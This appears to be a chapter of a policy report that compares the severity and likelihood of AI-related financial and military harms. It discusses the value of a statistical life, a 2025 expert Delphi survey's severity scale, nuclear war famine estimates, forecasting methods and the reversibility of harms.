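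The harm done by lost output depends on how the loss is spread across people. Economists often assume that halving a person's income does the same harm whatever the starting income, which makes the harm proportional to ln(income before ÷ income after). Suppose a hundred people who earn £30,000 each lose £270,000 between them. If everyone loses £2,700, the total harm is 100 × ln(30,000/27,300), or about 9.4. If ten people lose £27,000 each and the rest lose nothing, it is 10 × ln(30,000/3,000), or about 23, which is more than twice as much. A crisis that ruins a minority is therefore worse than an equally costly one whose losses are spread evenly, and unemployment benefits can reduce its severity without restoring any output.

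### Putting a value on a death

Governments compare output with deaths using the *value of a statistical life*, the sum a society is willing to pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to lower their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. Economists infer these sums partly from wages, since workers usually want more money for more dangerous jobs.

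The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021, updated March 2026) currently sets the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million. The figure was $9.1 million in 2012 and has risen with prices and incomes. By this measure, the thirty deaths in the air strike come to $426 million. The payment outage would be equally severe if each of the ten million customers would have paid about $43 to avoid it. Many people will refuse to accept that enough spoiled weekends can outweigh thirty deaths, but they then have to reject simple addition for at least some harms.

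Another objection is that the method undervalues people in poor countries. Willingness to pay depends on ability to pay, so an analyst who scales the US figure in proportion to income would value a life at $710,000 in a country with a twentieth of US incomes. AI targeting errors there would then look minor beside a modest loss on Wall Street. A poor country's own government has good reason to use a lower figure, because spending $14 million on one safer junction could take money from clinics that would save more lives. But that reason applies to how a government spends its own budget and doesn't justify valuing lives by income in a ranking of global harms, which should use one value for everyone.

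Economists also designed the method for small risks. A worker who accepts $142 for an extra 1 in 100,000 chance of death would not accept $14.2 million to die for certain. At the official value, five billion deaths would cost about $71,000 trillion, which is nearly 600 times the world's yearly output and more than anyone could pay to prevent them. For disasters on that scale, it is more honest to report the number of deaths and use the money figure only to check which harm is larger.

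Even within one country, officials disagree about whether every death should count the same. The US consumer safety regulator proposed valuing the prevention of a child's death at twice the adult figure. A notice in the Federal Register (2026) cites a 2023 comment by W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who specialises in such estimates, that this approach had no sound rationale. The choice would affect how severely a mistaken strike on a school is rated, but a factor of two is small compared with the differences below.

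### The exchange rate hidden in the survey's scale

The severity scale in the 2025 expert survey by Saeri and colleagues unintentionally implied a value of life. The scale had five levels and covered ten types of harm, including deaths, financial loss and damage to democracy. Its top level, catastrophic, began at more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion of financial loss, which equates each death with a loss of $100,000.

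At $10 million per life, a round figure somewhat below the official US value, 1 million deaths are equivalent to a loss of $10 trillion. That is a hundred times the financial threshold. The full scale, which MIT FutureTech has published online, also implies different values per life at different levels.

| Point on the scale | Deaths | Financial loss | Implied value of a death |
|---|---|---|---|
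| Bottom of "substantial" | 1 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Top of "severe" | 1 million | $10 billion | $10,000 |
| Bottom of "catastrophic" | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

Every value in the last column is far below $10 million, so the scale favours finance throughout, especially at the top of "severe". This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a financial pathway has a 20 per cent chance of causing a $100 billion loss, and a military one has a 2 per cent chance of killing 1 million people. Both outcomes sit at the catastrophic threshold, so an analyst who compares only the chances of catastrophe would rate the financial risk ten times larger. If each death is valued at $10 million, the expected loss is $20 billion for finance and $200 billion for the military, which makes the military risk ten times larger.

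Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors might not be equivalent, but argue that they needed a common scale to compare 24 risks. They first set the financial threshold for catastrophe at $10 billion, which would have implied $10,000 per death. They raised it after a pilot because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. The change left a gap, so a $50 billion loss is too big for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic". The loss of output in the Bank of England's scenario, about £66 billion ($88 billion at $1.33 to the pound), falls into the same gap.

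The experts' answers may be less skewed than the arithmetic implies. The scale describes catastrophic financial loss as "economic collapse", yet $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's yearly output, so experts who pictured a collapse would have had a much larger loss in mind. They were also told to use the highest level that applied to any type of harm. A war that killed hundreds of thousands would probably destroy over $100 billion of property, and so would count as catastrophic anyway. The distortion is therefore greatest for harms that kill people without destroying much wealth, such as a long series of mistaken strikes in a poor country. The survey ranked types of risk rather than domains, so the bias affects a comparison of finance and the military only if somebody reuses the scale to make one. A simple fix is to record deaths and financial losses separately and convert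 between them at a stated rate. At $10 million per life, the financial threshold that matches 1 million deaths is $10 trillion.

### What the 2008 crisis cost

A loss of $10 trillion is plausible. *How Bad Was It?* (2013), by Tyler Atkinson, David Luttrell and Harvey Rosenblum of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated that the 2007–09 financial crisis cost the United States $6 trillion to $14 trillion of output, or 40 to 90 per cent of one year's production. The estimate compares actual output with its earlier trend. If the boom before the crisis had pushed output above a sustainable level, some of it would have been lost anyway, and the true cost of the crisis is lower.

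At $10 million per life, the estimated financial loss of $6 trillion to $14 trillion is equivalent to 600,000 to 1.4 million deaths. By the same measure, an AI targeting system that caused 10,000 wrongful deaths would do $100 billion of harm, a sixtieth of the lower estimate. So military harms are not always more severe than financial ones. Some readers may find this comparison repugnant because they think killing civilians is a wrong as well as a loss. That is a serious moral position, and the value of a statistical life doesn't account for it.

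Financial crises may also cause deaths, but researchers disagree about how many. *Impact of 2008 global economic crisis on suicide* (Chang et al., 2013) estimated that 54 countries had about 4,900 more suicides in 2009 than earlier trends predicted. Those deaths would add $49 billion, less than 1 per cent of the lower output estimate. *Economic downturns, universal health coverage, and cancer mortality* (Maruthappu et al., 2016) linked the crisis to about 260,000 extra cancer deaths in OECD countries, which would add $2.6 trillion. That estimate rests on a statistical association between unemployment and cancer deaths, so it is weak evidence that the crisis caused the extra deaths.

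*Lives vs. Livelihoods* (Finkelstein and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect in the United States. A rise in unemployment as large as the one after 2008 lowered the age-adjusted yearly death rate by about 2.3 per cent, partly because air pollution fell. The crisis could therefore do great harm to health, do little harm or even improve it. Lost output is the firmer basis for judging the crisis's severity, with deaths reported beside it as a range.

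### How many people a nuclear war could kill

A nuclear war would kill people with blast, fire and radiation, but famine causes most of the deaths in the highest estimates. Burning cities would produce soot, and rain could not wash out any soot that rose above the clouds. That soot would block sunlight for years and cool the surface, so crops would fail even in countries that no bomb had hit. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) cites projections that 0.26 to 5.3 billion people could lack enough food two years after a war. Three of the scenarios behind that range follow.

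| War | Weapons | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan, smaller | 100 | 27 million | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan, larger | 500 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| United States and allies against Russia | 4,400 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

These figures assume that countries stop exporting food, that people eat all the stored food in the first year, and that farmers don't switch to hardier crops. They also assume that half the grain that normally feeds livestock goes to people, and that each country gives as many people as possible enough to live on and the rest nothing. But in the same models, if the world shared its food equally, wasted none at home and fed all its livestock grain to people, even the larger war between India and Pakistan would leave enough for everyone. So the number without food in that war could be 2.5 billion or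 close to zero, depending on what governments did afterwards.

Neither extreme is a safe assumption. *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) describes a trading system that copes with minor disruptions but is vulnerable to major ones, which makes generous worldwide sharing hard to count on. However, *Food System Adaptation and Maintaining Trade Could Mitigate Global Famine* (Rivers, Hinge and colleagues, 2024) argues that continued trade and foods that need little sunlight could feed the world, even with as much soot as in the largest war in the table. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) concludes that the United States, given some warning, could probably feed itself on industrially produced food even with no farming. That is encouraging for a rich country with its factories intact, but it is little evidence about a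 poor country or one that has been bombed.

Other critics doubt that so much soot would stay up. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, simulated the smaller war between India and Pakistan. Their fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the 5 million tonnes that earlier studies assumed. But most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres, where weather soon removed it, and none of their simulations produced a nuclear winter. When they placed 5 million tonnes high in the atmosphere, they got cooling similar to the earlier results, so the dispute is mostly about how high the soot rises.

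Scientists who expect a worse outcome reply that the Los Alamos team simulated only 40 minutes of fire, in an area more like a suburb than a city centre, and left out the heat released by condensing water, which would lift the smoke further. A later study of the same war, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, suggests that both groups could be partly right. According to ZME Science, it found cooling of 1 to 1.5°C if dense city districts burned and little or no effect if only suburbs did. Both simulations covered a hundred small weapons, so they don't settle what would follow the war with 4,400.

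That largest war may also be unrealistically large. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes 2,000 warheads for a major exchange, and judges that states would more likely use about half their arsenals than all of them. The report includes no modelling of its own and does not review radioactive fallout. It finds that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the detonations to the effects on harvests.

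Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to predict severe cooling after a nuclear war, while those at weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories' interests have shaped their judgement, though he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027. Until then, uncertainty about nuclear winter gives no grounds for assuming that most people would survive, as the physicist Max Tegmark argues in *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015).

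This dispute does not affect the comparison with finance. Even if the smaller war caused no famine, its 27 million direct deaths would equal $270 trillion at $10 million per life, or 19 to 45 times the Dallas estimates. Using the highest estimate of US losses, the 2008 crisis would be equally severe only if a life were valued at about $520,000, or about $1 million if those losses were doubled to allow for the rest of the world. A nuclear war is more severe than a financial crisis at any value of life that a rich country uses for its own citizens. It is unclear how much of the chance of such a war comes from AI.

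### Damage to institutions

Some harms, such as a cancelled election or a lasting loss of trust in bank records, involve neither market losses nor deaths. The first use of a nuclear weapon since 1945 could also make later use more acceptable, even if it killed few people.

The survey's scale included such harms but rated them oddly. It rated the breakdown of democratic institutions and an authoritarian takeover as "severe", the same level as a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion. It rated a permanent worldwide dictatorship as "catastrophic", the same level as 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such a dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths, which would raise its dollar equivalent from $10 trillion to $1,000 trillion.

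One way to compare institutional damage with deaths and financial loss is to count its consequences, such as political killings and lost investment. This is necessary but incomplete, since most people would object to losing their vote even under a dictator who kept the economy growing. Killings may also be counted twice if they appear elsewhere in the list.

Another way is to calculate how much the institution would have to be worth to change the ranking. Suppose that in a country of 50 million people, an AI-assisted coup would kill 2,000 and a bank collapse would cost $500 billion. At $10 million per death, the deaths come to $20 billion, so the coup is worse if losing democracy does more than $480 billion of harm, or $9,600 per person. If the dictatorship lasted ten years, that would be $960 per person a year. Citizens and ministers will disagree about whether their freedom is worth that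 much, but they will be debating the figure that determines the ranking.

### When one rare disaster outweighs everything else

*Tail risk* is the part of a risk that comes from very rare, very large outcomes. When it dominates, an average of severity ratings can hide most of the expected harm. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* summarises each risk by averaging five severity levels, numbered 1 to 5 and weighted by likelihood. In its worked example, harm has a 20 per cent chance of being negligible, 30 per cent minor, 30 per cent substantial, 15 per cent severe and 5 per cent catastrophic, which averages 2.55. The catastrophic outcome contributes only 0.25 of that, about a tenth.

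If a substantial outcome kills 50 people, a severe one 10,000 and a catastrophic one 1 million, the expected number of deaths is about 51,500. The 5 per cent chance of catastrophe accounts for 50,000 of them, or 97 per cent. The average score is misleading because the step from severe to catastrophic multiplies deaths by a hundred but adds only one point, the same as the step from negligible to minor.

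An average of past losses can mislead too. A disaster that would kill 2 million people and has a 1 in 200 chance of happening each year causes an expected 10,000 deaths a year, but there is a 78 per cent chance that it won't happen in fifty years. An official who averaged the losses over those fifty years would conclude that the risk was negligible. A better summary gives the expected loss, the loss in a typical year and the loss in the worst plausible case, so readers can see whether one event accounts for nearly all of the expected loss.

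Some people would give the worst cases more weight than their expected loss. Households similarly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to claim, because losing a home hurts more than many small losses of the same total value. A society can rebuild one lost city with help from the others, but it may not be able to rebuild if it loses them all. A disaster that ended civilisation would also harm people not yet born, whom an ordinary count of deaths leaves out.

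One argument against giving extra weight to large disasters is that it is unfair to the victims of smaller ones. Expected loss already accounts for a disaster's size, so extra weight means that a person killed in a mistaken strike counts for less than a person killed in a nuclear war. Estimates for the worst cases are also the least reliable, and so are easy to exaggerate. A one in a million chance of 5 billion deaths amounts to 5,000 expected deaths, but nobody can test whether the chance should have been one in a billion.

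Giving extra weight to deaths in larger disasters can reverse a funding decision. For example, one programme might be certain to save 1,000 people from targeting errors, while another would remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of a war that kills 5 million, which saves 500 people on average. The first programme saves twice as many people in expectation, but anyone who thinks a death in the war should count for more than twice as much would fund the second. Extra weight is easier to defend when survivors could not recover than when the only argument for it is the large number of deaths.

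## Estimating how likely each harm is

Nuclear war would be far more severe than a financial crisis, but ranking them by expected loss also requires an estimate of how likely each is, which is usually less reliable than the estimate of severity. Estimates of what the 2008 crisis cost the United States differ by a factor of two or three, while estimates of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe can differ by a factor of more than a hundred, even among people who have spent weeks discussing the same evidence.

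An analyst can estimate the chance of a rare event by counting how often it has happened, multiplying the chances of the steps that lead to it, or asking experts. Counting works much better for finance than for the military.

### Counting past events

Financial crises are common enough that analysts can estimate their likelihood from past records. Suppose twenty similar countries have kept good records for fifty years and had 40 serious banking crises between them. That is 40 crises in 1,000 country-years, so the yearly chance of a crisis in one country is about 4 per cent, and the chance of at least one in five years is about 18 per cent. This estimate is imperfect, because one crash can hit many countries at once and regulators change the rules afterwards, but it is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

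The same record can't show how much AI adds to the risk. If AI raised the yearly chance of a crisis from 4 to 5 per cent, the expected number of crises in the twenty countries over the next five years would rise from four to five, but luck alone could easily change the number by two in either direction. Detecting the difference would take much longer than five years.

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, but that record rules out only fairly high probabilities. If the yearly chance had been 3.6 per cent throughout, there would still have been a 1 in 20 chance of no use in those 81 years. There is hardly any record for nuclear use caused by AI. By the same test, five years without such use while AI was in the relevant systems would be compatible with a yearly chance as high as 45 per cent. Nobody thinks the chance is that high, but a lower estimate has to rest on other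 evidence.

Near misses, such as the Soviet false alarm of 1983, help a little by showing how often the early steps towards a disaster occur, but they don't show how likely the last step was. Suppose historians agree on ten occasions when nuclear war seemed close. If each had a 10 per cent chance of ending in war, the world had a 35 per cent chance of avoiding war all ten times, compared with 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. The absence of war is therefore only weak evidence for the lower figure. Governments also keep some near misses secret, and the famous ones happened before modern AI.

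### Multiplying the steps of a pathway

Without a record, an analyst can split a pathway into steps and estimate each one. For example, a nuclear launch in response to an AI system's false alarm might require four things to happen within five years:

1. An AI system reports an attack that isn't happening.
2. The report comes during a crisis, when an attack seems believable.
3. The officers on duty accept the report and pass it on.
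4. The leader orders a launch before anybody finds the error.

If each step has a 10 per cent chance, the chance of all four is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. These numbers and the ones that follow are invented.

Now suppose that people defer to the machine. The officers have watched the software perform well for years, so they accept its report half the time. The leader hears that the software and the officers agree, and launches half the time. The chance becomes 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, or 1 in 400. That is 25 times as high as before, although the software makes no more mistakes.

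The multiplication is valid only if each number is the chance of a step given that all the earlier steps have happened. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

P(all four) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3)

In this formula, the probability that a leader orders a nuclear strike means the probability just after trusted officers have confirmed an attack. It is easy to picture an ordinary day instead and put in the wrong number.

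Steps can also depend on each other through a shared cause. Suppose that to start a bank run, criminals must find a flaw in a payment company's software, get past its defences, disable the backups and spread a convincing rumour. An analyst judges that each of these four steps has a 10 per cent chance of success on average, and multiplies to get 0.01 per cent for all four. But one very capable AI model could help with every step. Say the criminals have a 1 in 10 chance of getting such a model, and each step has a 70 per cent chance of success with it and about a 3.3 per cent chance without it. The average for each step is still 10 per cent, but the chance that all four succeed is now about 2.4 per cent, 240 times the analyst's answer. Nearly all of that comes from the case in which the criminals have the model.

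This kind of dependence is probably normal for AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* concludes that AI risk arises from interactions between capable tools and the institutions and infrastructure around them, not within a single domain. Dependence can also lower a risk. For example, officers who catch one false alarm will probably be more suspicious of the next.

Even when an analyst handles dependence correctly, small errors multiply. If the true chance of each step in the nuclear example were 5 per cent, the total would be about 0.0006 per cent. At 20 per cent per step, it would be 0.16 per cent, more than 250 times as high. A chain also covers only one route to the disaster, and the analyst may not think of others. For example, a leader might launch because AI misread ordinary intelligence or because a hacker faked the warning.

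A chain is therefore better at showing which step matters most than at producing a total. It can also expose disagreements that a single number would hide. Two people can give the same probability of a large nuclear war when one thinks first use is unlikely but hard to contain and the other thinks it is more likely but easier to contain, and they should support different policies as a result. The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) examined how far skilled forecasters and subject experts agreed on the chance of nuclear use and of escalation after it.

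### Asking experts and forecasters

The third method is to ask people for their judgement. The second method often depends on it, because somebody has to supply the numbers for a chain. An analyst can ask specialists, who understand how a harm might happen, or forecasters, who have a record of being right about other things. Researchers call the most accurate forecasters *superforecasters*. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a tournament sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, showed that tracking people's accuracy can identify superforecasters.

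*AIA Forecaster* (2025) cites research in which the combined forecasts of a crowd often beat those of experts, and notes that experts often forecast poorly in their own field. But researchers can only measure accuracy on questions whose outcomes are known, and most of those resolve within a few months or years, so nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars.

Superforecasters have also done badly on AI itself. Between 2021 and 2023, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, collected forecasts of how well AI would score on standard tests. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the superforecasters' predictions fell furthest short of the actual scores. Machine-learning researchers did better in the second year, but the superforecasters were still too low. These errors count against superforecasters' judgement of what AI will be able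 to do, and less against their judgement of what people will do with it.

### The Delphi study of 272 experts

Saeri and colleagues, based mainly at MIT and the University of Queensland, surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries from September to November 2025. Each expert needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research. The survey was a *Delphi study*, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

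The experts judged 24 risks, but each rated only those they claimed to know about. The number of raters therefore ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for the difficulty of understanding how AI systems reach their decisions. Cyberattacks and weapons had 84 raters.

For each risk, a rater divided 100 points among five severity levels for the period to September 2030. Twenty points on the top level meant a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as more than 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The raters did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which governments and organisations add no new protections against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. Between rounds, raters saw charts of everyone's answers and the anonymous reasons given for them.

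The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 95% interval | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics (unsafe racing between developers or states) | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
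| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. With mitigations, five stayed above 10 per cent: the top three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). No risk fell below 5 per cent.

The intervals show how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts. They overlap so much that the order within the table is uncertain, and they don't account for the possibility that such experts are wrong as a group. The fall from 21 to 12 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons is also hard to interpret, because raters saw only a one-sentence description of the mitigations and may have had quite different policies in mind.

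Combining the results as if the risks were independent would be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high joint probability, because they did not ask for one and the catastrophes are probably correlated. The categories also overlap, so an AI model that helps somebody make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two.

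### What the percentages measure

Some raters seem to have counted losses that are already happening. In comments on cyberattacks, fraud and false information, experts wrote that damage already exceeded a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year. The scale contained no such level, but $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. These raters apparently added up many small losses, whereas Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a catastrophic outcome as "an event". Both readings are reasonable, but they give very different answers. Someone who expects ordinary cybercrime to continue could put nearly all 100 points on catastrophe without expecting any disaster.

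A few such raters could account for most of an average. Suppose a fifth of the people who rated cyberattacks and weapons put the chance of catastrophe at 100 per cent and the rest put it at 1 per cent. The average would be about 21 per cent, although no rater gave a figure near that. The published comments don't show how many raters reasoned this way, but Saeri and colleagues report that experts differed sharply over how likely catastrophic outcomes were. They describe the figures as a summary of what experts believe, not as real-world frequencies.

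Self-selection probably raised the figures too. The team invited 826 experts directly or through colleagues, and 163 of them completed the survey. Others volunteered through a public form. People who think AI is dangerous have more reason to complete such a survey. This could change the ranking as well as the figures, because different people rated different risks and the increase may not have been equal across them. A field with unusually worried specialists would move up the list.

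Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues state that the bank did not influence the data, the analysis or the reporting. Two of the bank's staff joined the panel, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. Two people among 272 cannot have moved the averages far, and the list of 24 risks came from an existing repository, so the funding is a smaller problem than self-selection.

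The ratings may also be out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that in spring 2026, experts on another panel expected AI to have a larger impact than they had expected nine months earlier. Some of the Delphi raters might also give higher figures today.

### Why the study does not rank finance against the military

The Delphi study contains no probability for a financial crisis caused by AI. The risk of banks selling at the same time because their models are similar would probably fall under "multi-agent risks", which includes cascading failures among AI systems. Fraud and cyberattacks on banks fall under two other categories. Readers can't work out a figure for finance from these categories, because each also covers harms unrelated to banks.

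Military AI has the opposite problem, because its most obvious category covers too much. The 21.0 per cent for cyberattacks and weapons includes autonomous weapons, biological weapons and ordinary criminal hacking. The published average would be the same whether raters attributed 1 of those 21 points to military AI or 15. Some harms from military AI also fall outside the category. For example, an officer trusting a faulty target list fits better under overreliance on AI.

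The study rates the vulnerability of sectors, and MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* lists finance, national security and information as the most vulnerable. But the study defined vulnerability as how exposed a group is to a risk and how badly the group itself would be harmed, so the ratings don't measure harm to anyone else. When an army bombs a clinic by mistake, for example, most of the harm falls on people outside the army, and a banking crisis would also harm people outside finance. The ratings alone therefore don't justify putting the two domains near the top of a ranking or treating them as equal.

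### The gap between experts and forecasters

Forecasting tournaments have produced far lower figures than the Delphi study. Saeri and colleagues cite tournament estimates of between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but note that the tournaments defined a catastrophe much more strictly, as about 800 million deaths instead of 1 million. An event that large would be much rarer, so both sets of figures could be right.

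Specialists and superforecasters still give clearly different answers to the same question. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 forecasters about threats including AI, nuclear war and disease. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median forecasts for catastrophe and human extinction by 2100. Opinions hardly converged, even though the tournament rewarded persuasion (Karger, 2023, *Forecasting existential risks*). Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*) asked 110 specialists and 41 superforecasters a narrower question, how likely nuclear weapons are to kill at least 10 million people by 2045. PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* gives the superforecasters' answer.

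The widest gap comes from *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, whose organisers chose 22 participants because they already disagreed about AI. It shows how far apart informed people can be, but this selection means it exaggerates the usual distance between experts and superforecasters.

The last row below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of the institute's standing panel in May and June 2026.

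| Event | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2100 | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction by 2100 | 6% | 1% |
| At least 10 million deaths from nuclear weapons by 2045 | 5% | 1% |
| Existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 (22 participants) | 20% | 0.12% (mostly superforecasters) |
| AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% |

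The gap is reversed in the last row. Superforecasters seem quite willing to believe that AI will cause serious harm, and they mainly doubt extreme outcomes. This matters for the ranking because the two groups roughly agree about harms like a financial crisis or a series of mistaken strikes, but not about harms like nuclear war.

Superforecasters start from how often similar things have happened, which makes them less likely to be swayed by vivid stories but can mislead them when a technology is new. Experts know of dangers that outsiders miss, but they often chose their field because it worried them. Relying on only one group would be hard to justify, so a government can test whether its ranking changes when it uses the superforecasters' estimates instead of the experts'. Each group's average also hides how much its members disagree and how uncertain each of them is. Murphy, Rosenberg and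 colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, attribute about half the variation in that panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

The 2026 survey also provides a check on the Delphi study. Both groups put the chance of such an event by 2031 at one in four, assuming that one happens by 2050. Multiplying this by each group's estimate for 2050 gives about 16 per cent for the experts and 18 per cent for the superforecasters. These figures cover AI events of every kind, and 50 deaths are enough to qualify. Yet the Delphi average for cyberattacks and weapons alone was 21 per cent, with a threshold of 1 million deaths and a shorter period. The Delphi scale also included damage to rights and institutions, which explains some of the difference. The remaining difference suggests that the Delphi figures are too high to use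 as the chance of a single disaster.

Forecasters in the 2026 survey most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by autonomous or AI-assisted military systems. None of the other surveys comes as close to separating military AI from cyber risk. But the forecasts cover events that might kill as few as 50 people, so they don't show which source is more likely to kill millions.

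### Estimating what AI adds to a high background risk

One Delphi rater asked whether to count the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The rater's example was a formula that doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some of them die. The alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance might not cover. If most of those patients would never have had the test, abandoning the formula might save few of them, and the harm the formula adds is much smaller than the total harm.

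Analysts can better estimate the risk AI adds by asking the same people how likely a harm is with and without AI, with everything else unchanged. Subtracting separate estimates of the background risk and the total works poorly when both are uncertain. If the yearly chance of a financial crisis is between 2 and 6 per cent without AI and between 3 and 7 per cent with it, the difference could be anything from minus 3 to plus 5 percentage points. An expert who is too pessimistic about crises will probably be too pessimistic in both answers, so the ratio between them may still be useful. If she says 8 per cent without AI and 10 per cent with it, the ratio is 1.25. If the historical rate is 4 per cent, the analyst multiplies it by 1.25 to get 5 per cent with AI, an added risk of 1 percentage point a year.

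The Forecasting Research Institute used paired questions of this kind for cybercrime. Losses reported to the FBI reached nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The effect of faster progress is the $24 billion difference between the two scenarios. Comparing the rapid scenario with 2025 would overstate that effect, because about $25 billion of the $49 billion increase also occurs in the slow scenario. The $24 billion doesn't capture everything AI adds, since the slow scenario also includes AI, and the scenarios may differ in other ways, such as how governments respond.

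The same approach can cover harms that have hardly ever happened. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI reached certain milestones, according to Longterm Wiki. If AI does reach them, the added risk is 1.2 percentage points, or at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

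Asking what share of the danger is "AI-related" is less reliable. In the 2026 survey, the median expert attributed about 67 per cent of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30 per cent if it is slow. Some forecasters argued that AI will be so involved in every danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. If so, a war that would have happened anyway could count as AI-related because the generals used AI to plan it, and the AI-related share would greatly overstate the risk AI adds.

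AI can also reduce the background risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, forecasters expected rapid progress to prevent over a million deaths from disease. A medical benefit doesn't cancel a military risk when an organization is deciding where to place a safety team. But if AI both prevents some false alarms and makes people too trusting of those that remain, only the net effect on the chance of war should count as added risk.

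For nuclear war, the forecasts of the background risk give a rough upper limit. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the experts' 5 per cent is about 1.2 per cent per five years, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent is about 0.24 per cent. If AI raised the risk by a tenth, it would add 0.12 percentage points to the experts' five-year figure and 0.024 to the superforecasters'. The four-step example with deferential officers gave 0.25 per cent for a single pathway, about as much as the superforecasters' estimate for all causes of nuclear war. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, because a launch might kill fewer than 10 million people. Even so, anyone who accepts the 0.25 per cent estimate has to believe either that the superforecasters are far too optimistic or that AI false alarms account for a very large part of the danger.

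## Which harms can be undone

Two risks can have the same expected loss and still call for different treatment, because people can correct some mistakes and not others. A bank that buys a faulty fraud detector can switch it off and repay the customers it wrongly blocked. An army that bombs the wrong house because of faulty targeting software can switch the software off too, but it can't bring back the family it killed.

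### Four measures of reversibility

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein suggests that reversibility may be a matter of degree, so the useful question is how much it would take to restore the earlier state. Taken literally, no harm is reversible, because time runs in one direction. Sunstein gives the example of someone who plays tennis for an afternoon and can't get that afternoon back for work.

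Four measures are useful for judging how reversible a harm is: whether anybody can restore the earlier state, how long that takes, what it costs, and whether the people who suffered the harm are the ones who recover. The last is easy to miss. Hiroshima has recovered as a city and has far more inhabitants today than before the atomic bomb, but its recovery did not help the people who died there in 1945.

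| Harm | Can people restore the earlier state? | How long it takes | Main cost | Who recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty trades | Usually, by cancelling them | Hours or days | Losses for traders who relied on them | Most of those who lost money |
| A failed bank | Usually, with new capital | Days to months | Public or shareholders' money | Depositors, but not firms that closed meanwhile |
| A banking crisis | Average income, usually | Often more than six years | Years of lost income | The average person, but not everyone |
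| A mistaken air strike | Buildings only | Months or years | Rebuilding | Survivors, in part |
| Nuclear use | Cities, perhaps | Decades | Rebuilding on a huge scale | Mostly people born later or elsewhere |

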